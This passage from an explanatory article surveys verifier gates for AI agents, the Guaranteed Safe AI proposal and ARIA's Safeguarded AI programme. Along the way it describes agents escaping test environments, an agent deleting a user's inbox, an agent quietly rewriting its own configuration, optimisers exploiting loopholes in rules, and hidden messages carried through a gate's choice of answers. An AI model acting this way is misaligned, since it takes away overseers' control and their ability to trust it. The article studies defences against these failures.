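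Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had more success, since Qwen3-8B got the same retail results with rules written by Sonnet 4.5 as with rules written by hand. Customer-service policies are probably easier to translate than most texts, because companies already write them as lists of conditions. But the compensation rule still went wrong, even though it is about as simple as a policy rule can be.

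### Why the results differ

Weak models explain only part of the verifier tax. A model that completes a fifth of its tasks when nothing goes wrong won't complete many after the verifier blocks an action. But Agent-C nearly quadrupled Qwen3-8B's compliant completions on the same retail benchmark, even though Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model in that study.

The kind of check matters more. A language-model verifier can miss violations and reject harmless calls, and each rejection means running the model again. A formula checked against a record avoids both errors if the formula is right, and a customer's persuasive story can't change the result.

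The response an agent gets after a block also seems to matter, although no study isolates its effect. The verifier in the study by Sah and colleagues explained its rejections, so an explanation alone isn't enough. Reddy, Challaram and Basu describe an airline task in which the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. After a block, Agent-C makes the model write another call, and SOTERIA shows it the rest of a plan. The closest comparison to SOTERIA without a plan is AgentSpec, using SOTERIA's rules translated into its own format. Opus completed 56% of the airline tasks without a violation under AgentSpec and 88% under SOTERIA, so a capable model appears to benefit considerably from being shown how to proceed.

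Recovery becomes more important as tasks get longer. If a gate blocks a share b of steps, and the agent recovers from each block with probability r, independently each time, its chance of getting through H steps without a fatal block is

(1 − b(1 − r))^H

If a hard gate blocks 5% of steps and the agent recovers from 80% of those blocks, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time. If it recovers from 95% of them, that rises to about 78%. The gate keeps violations at zero in both cases, so the agent's ability to recover determines how much work it completes.

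Evidence on long tasks is limited and less favourable. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of 43 tasks without a guard and 8 with SOTERIA. SOTERIA has the higher success rate only because 8 of the 13 unguarded completions broke a rule and so did not count as successes. Many of the Toolathlon rules are good habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it or reading a file back after writing it. A user who only wants a correct file might reasonably prefer the unguarded agent.

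The cost of enforcement also depends on the type of task. SOTERIA makes a new plan after every customer message, which made airline and retail tasks about 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive as without a guard. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and SOTERIA made them cheaper because the agent wasted fewer steps. With Opus, they cost $0.43 per task, compared with $0.97 without a guard.

A hard gate is relatively low-risk in customer service because an agent that gets stuck can transfer the customer to a person. A few minutes of that person's time usually costs the company less than a wrongly cancelled flight.

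## The proposal to put general AI behind a world model and a verifier

A customer-service gate checks a few dozen rules against a short list of tools, but an AI system that could balance a power grid, plan experiments and write software would have no such list of actions or effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to build envelopes for systems like that. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

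They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

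The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose an AI proposes tomorrow's schedule for a region's power stations. The world model would give the load on every transmission line for any demand within a stated range, and the specification would cap the load on each line. The verifier would have to prove that the schedule keeps every line under its cap for every demand in the range. A gate would release only schedules that have this proof. The AI can be as opaque as any language model, because the proof is about the schedule rather than the AI. The verifier could also prove something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of an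 overload.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
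| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules that contain learned concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
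| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level isn't always hard to reach. The mask that forces JSON output is at level 5 for world models because its guarantee holds in every possible world. Most of the shields and gates in the previous sections use hand-written rules for limited properties, which puts them at level 3 for specifications. A general AI would need a specification closer to level 6, which nobody has written.

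A weak component also limits what the others can achieve. A flawless proof about a black-box simulator guarantees only what happens in the simulator.

### What ARIA built, changed and dropped

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. Under the original plan, researchers would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would get £18 million to develop the machine learning for a general workflow built around those tools. Other teams would then use the resulting "gatekeeper" in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

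The work on tools went ahead. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, many of them on representing uncertainty or on category theory, a branch of mathematics that helps combine different kinds of model. Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner. A dedicated team also seemed much less valuable, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway.

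ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

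Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple when he became an adviser, gives the reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. She writes that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had also worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it now considers false.

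By late 2026, the programme had theory, a toolkit still in development and some industry-specific models, such as those of pharmaceutical supply chains. It had cancelled the general gatekeeper workflow before anyone built it, so the cancellation isn't evidence that a gatekeeper would fail technically.

### Five premises

The case for putting general AI behind such a gate depends on five premises:

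1. People can specify the effects they consider unacceptable.
2. A world model can put reliable limits on the effects of an action.
3. Someone can find proofs for systems of this size, and a trustworthy program can check them.
4. Every effect of the AI passes through the gate.
5. What the gate permits is useful enough to compete with AI that has no gate.

The guarantee needs all of the first four. If only the fifth is false, the result is a safe system that few people use.

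### Specifying unacceptable effects

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on the reader and the situation. People also disagree about borderline cases.

Even a long list of clear prohibitions may not help much. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to win building contracts and forbids it to pay officials. The agent might hire an official's cousin as a consultant. If the company forbids that too, the agent might make a donation to the official's favourite football club. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. A strong optimiser picks the best-scoring action that the rules allow, and the best-scoring one is often a close relative of the action they forbid, because it works for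 the same reason:

a* = the a in E that maximises U(a)

Here E is the set of permitted actions and U is the agent's objective. Suppose E contains 1,000 plans, one of them harmful, and the harmful one scores highest on U. An agent that chose at random would pick it 0.1% of the time, but a perfect optimiser would pick it every time. A gap in the rules that rarely matters with a weak agent can therefore matter constantly with a strong one. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about proxies for harm, which may match people's judgments well in normal situations but diverge from those judgments once an AI optimises against the proxies. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning.

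Their main answer is to write conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The company could permit payments only to suppliers on an approved list, which would exclude the cousin and the football club even if nobody had thought of them. The AI must also be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further once it complies. AI can help draft specifications by finding cases where two candidates conflict, which people can then settle.

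A list of approved actions works well when people can name the good ones, but it works badly for an agent that is valuable because it finds actions nobody has thought of, since the list excludes them.

Actions can also be acceptable separately but harmful together. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) describe a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests fetching a bowl, which is harmless, but the child later puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The remedy from control engineering is to define unsafe states of the world and work backwards to the actions that could lead to them, as the shields for games do. The chatbot would then ask for a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

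This requires someone to know how the actions combine. That is easy for payments, because the amounts can be added. If ten agents may each send €500 a day to any one account, together they can send it €5,000 a day, and a shared ledger would let the gates stop this. It is harder for information. One agent might tell a caller when a building's guards change shift, another which door has a broken lock, and a third where the owner keeps the paintings. No simple sum shows when such answers together amount to a burglary plan. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that individually aligned components can still produce harmful behaviour when they interact.

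The premise is therefore plausible for harms that people can express as limits on measurable quantities, such as loads, doses and payments, but much less plausible for harms that result from what people learn or believe.

### Bounding effects with a world model

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for AI, objects that a proof about a model of the world isn't a proof about the world. Dickson's example is the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. The software was guaranteed to run as designed, but the guarantee didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also argues that predicting real effects would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody has for most of the world.

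Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees, rather than exactly 43, is still right if the temperature turns out to be 44, and its prediction is enough to prove that a part which melts at 60 degrees will stay solid. A model that predicts bounds also needs less precise starting conditions. Robust shields for games work this way, by covering every probability in an interval.

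This is a good reply for engineered systems, but the bound still has to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what happens when it might not be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For a 95% guarantee over 1,000 steps, ε can be no more than about 1 in 20,000. Someone also has to determine the actual value of ε, which the formula does not help with.

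Defenders of the proposal add a second layer, a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup if they differ. They point to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. Nobody has proved how large the error in that approximation can be, so a monitor would have to catch any deviation. This is fine for table tennis, where a missed ball only loses a point, but for some harms a monitor could not detect a deviation until the harm had happened.

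People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and making the verifier check all of them. Bajcsy and Fisac likewise want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour. But they report that pessimistic models of people have tended to make machines overcautious, and they consider the right degree of pessimism an open problem.

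Suppose an assistant wants to tell a customer when a shop closes. If the world model allows the customer to do anything, the customer might break in after closing time, so the assistant can't send the message. If the world model leaves out burglars, the assistant can send the message, but the proof covers only honest customers. Somebody has to decide which people to leave out, and the guarantee depends mostly on that decision.

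Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that if AI can become dangerous enough for the most worrying scenarios, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Those scenarios, they reason, involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require it to predict the world well.

A verifier needs to know more than an AI with a harmful plan does. The AI needs only one plan to work and can correct it along the way, whereas the verifier has to limit the consequences of every action it permits before any of those consequences occur.

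Proponents' remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and a good reason to make them explicit, but it gives no reason to think the assumptions hold.

### Finding and checking the proofs

Until recently, the most obvious objection would have been the labour that proofs require. HACMS, a US defence research programme, showed that verified software can work in practice. Components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, held up under sustained attack by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

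AI has greatly weakened this objection. By late 2026, AI systems were settling long-open problems in mathematics and writing many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, and it works the same way whether the proof came from a mathematician or a machine.

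The same division of labour can apply to physical systems. The energy of a pendulum with friction keeps falling, and this can be used to prove that the pendulum comes to rest. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated controller can be very hard, but once an AI has proposed one, a checker only has to confirm that it keeps falling. Ammann hopes to handle neural networks that control power grids in a similar way, because finding an ordinary proof about them may be impractical.

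Verified program generation, in which AI writes a program and a proof that it meets its specification, is at an earlier stage than mathematics. AI writes the programs easily. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists that would have taken an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, but adds that the ability to verify such software has not kept up. SOTERIA's provable plans for customer service are a small example of what people want on a large scale.

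ARIA is now funding work to find out whether the methods are ready for industry-grade software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes £20 million for teams that work in eight-week sprints, so that they can set more ambitious goals as the AI improves. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

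Translating old code is another promising use. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI translate programs from C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make, into the safer language Rust, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one. Because the old program serves as most of the specification, a faithful translation would also copy its mistakes, so they want a separate proof that the translation is free of specified kinds of security flaw.

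For new programs, the specification has to come from somewhere else, and a proof shows only that the program meets it. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and an AI that is better at proving will only prove that it does faster.

Ammann concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The advances of 2026 therefore strongly support the premise about proofs but add little support for the other four. AI can help people draft specifications and world models, and can search them for mistakes. But no proof can establish that a specification matches what people meant, or that a model matches the world.

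### Effects that bypass the gate

A proof about an AI's official outputs covers only those outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that security incidents during testing increased pressure on governments to regulate.

Hardware can also undermine a gate whose software is perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. They propose building up from simple devices, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering. This would be a large undertaking, and most AI runs on ordinary chips. Someone who relies on a certificate also needs to know that it belongs to the machine they are using, which cryptographic signatures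 can help establish.

A subtler leak goes through the gate itself. If an AI may choose among several acceptable answers, it can hide a message in the choice. With k acceptable answers, each choice can carry up to

log₂ k bits

Suppose the specification for the power grid permits 1,024 schedules on a typical day, each with a valid proof of safety. Each day's choice can then carry 10 bits, so 1,000 days of choices can carry 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text.

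Defenders suggest requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which reduces the leak to one bit per request. A less strict version limits how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry. These measures make sense for problems with a well-defined best answer. But an essay or a business strategy has no single correct version, and a reader may act on it in ways the gate doesn't check.

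Engineers can therefore come close to making the premise true for a machine with a few narrow outputs, but it's mostly false today for a general agent with a web browser, a programming environment and human readers.

### Competing with AI that has no gate

A cautious verifier can also block useful things. To guarantee that a synthetic virus can't infect people, defenders of the approach have proposed checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. The virus would pass if none of its proteins could get it into a cell. The defenders accept that this rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, which rely on getting into cells. They also accept that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. This is a large concession for a proposal about general AI, since most people use general AI through conversation.

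Proponents argue that the approach would be useful in other markets. Ammann's examples are energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials, with benefits in the hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A world model for a power grid can serve successive generations of AI, which spreads its cost over time. Many narrow applications could also add up to wide coverage, even if no single gate is general.

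Adding a backup controller can also make the gate less restrictive. An advanced AI controls the system, and a simple, trusted controller can take over if needed. At each step, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next step or two, not that the AI will always behave safely. This gives the AI much more freedom, and each proof covers only a short period. The method requires a backup that can always restore safety, which is more likely to exist for a power grid than for a negotiation.

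Power companies and drug manufacturers will probably accept such limits, because a failure would cost them far more than a slower system does. But a gate protects people only from an AI whose operator chooses to install one, and somebody who wants to attack a power grid with an openly available model will not. The loss of ARIA's two political hopes, restricted access and an international agreement, therefore matters a great deal to the original argument. The move to cybersecurity makes sense because a verified firewall works whether or not the attacker's AI has a gate.

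### Filters that learn from simulated outcomes

If written world models are hard to get, the filter could instead learn from experience which actions end badly. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, October 2025) takes this approach with ReGuard, which monitors an agent built on a language model and replaces dangerous actions with safer ones.

The designer defines a failure margin ℓ, which measures how far the current state is from disaster. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total in the basket. The value of a state is the worst margin that lies ahead if the agent does everything it can to stay safe:

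V = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ )

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. An ideal filter would let the agent act freely until an action would make V negative, then switch to the policy that keeps V highest. The shields for games follow the same logic but use a table of states. ReGuard is a small language model that learns to estimate these values by acting in a simulator and observing the results. It reads the same kind of text description of the situation as the agent.

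Pandya and colleagues tested it in a driving simulation with obstacles. In the table, each filter chose the actions itself.

| Filter | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the filter that had the true state. One version could also protect several agents of different sizes without retraining. With a second classifier, which only looked for immediate danger and then stopped the simulation, the car crashed less often but hardly ever reached its goal. A real car at speed can't stop instantly as the simulation can, so ReGuard compares better than the crash figures suggest.

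In the shopping test, the agent had to get an overfull basket under $50 before checkout and had time to remove only five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting baskets, the same as the much larger GPT-4o, which had no special training. Three small models without the training each succeeded with four or five. Eight baskets are too few for these differences to mean much.

ReGuard could also advise a driver played by another language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in this test, so it measured how well the filter could persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the right manoeuvre.

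The approach gives up the guarantee. The formula describes a perfect filter, but ReGuard only estimates V, and nobody has bounded the error. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, classifying as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it could not have rescued the car. A failure rate of 18.8% is a big improvement on 59.4% but would be unacceptable on any road.

ReGuard also still needs a world model, in the form of a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong. Pandya and colleagues say that building such simulators remains an open problem for many kinds of agent. A driving simulator is easier to build than a simulator of office politics or financial markets. The filter also learns one fixed specification, so changing the rules means retraining it. Still, for tasks that people can simulate but not write down as equations, a learned filter is more realistic than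 a proof, and developers can add a few hard rules on top of it.

### Constraints for systems that keep changing

Both approaches assume that people can settle the specification before the AI starts work. Sheth and colleagues consider open-ended AI, which keeps producing things that are new to its observers, such as one scientific discovery after another. By definition, past observation can't prepare anyone for everything such a system will do. They conclude that certifying its safety once isn't enough, because a later output may exceed the acceptable risk even if every earlier one stayed below it. Constraints and oversight therefore have to change along with the system.

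Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. They also suggest limiting how much each new product may differ from the last, so that reviewers can keep up. Both measures would slow the system down, which they accept. They argue that speed, novelty and safety trade off against each other, and that the right balance depends on whether the system is making video games or medicines.

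They are right that a specification goes out of date when an AI starts doing new kinds of things, but their own examples show the value of constraints that don't change. In one, an agent working through a user's emails had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the conversation and dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The instruction could be lost this way because it was a soft constraint inside the agent's context, whereas a fixed gate on the delete command would have stayed in place.

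In another case, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. If an agent can edit its constraints, they will change with it, but not in the way Sheth and colleagues intend. A system must therefore not be able to revise its own envelope.

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework for guaranteed safe AI allows a certificate to cover a limited period, after which the AI must pass verification again or hand over to a safe fallback. People can then update the specification and the world model between periods, while the rules stay fixed within each one. The period has to be shorter than the time in which the AI could change so much that its certificate no longer describes it, and nobody yet knows how long that is for a system that improves itself.
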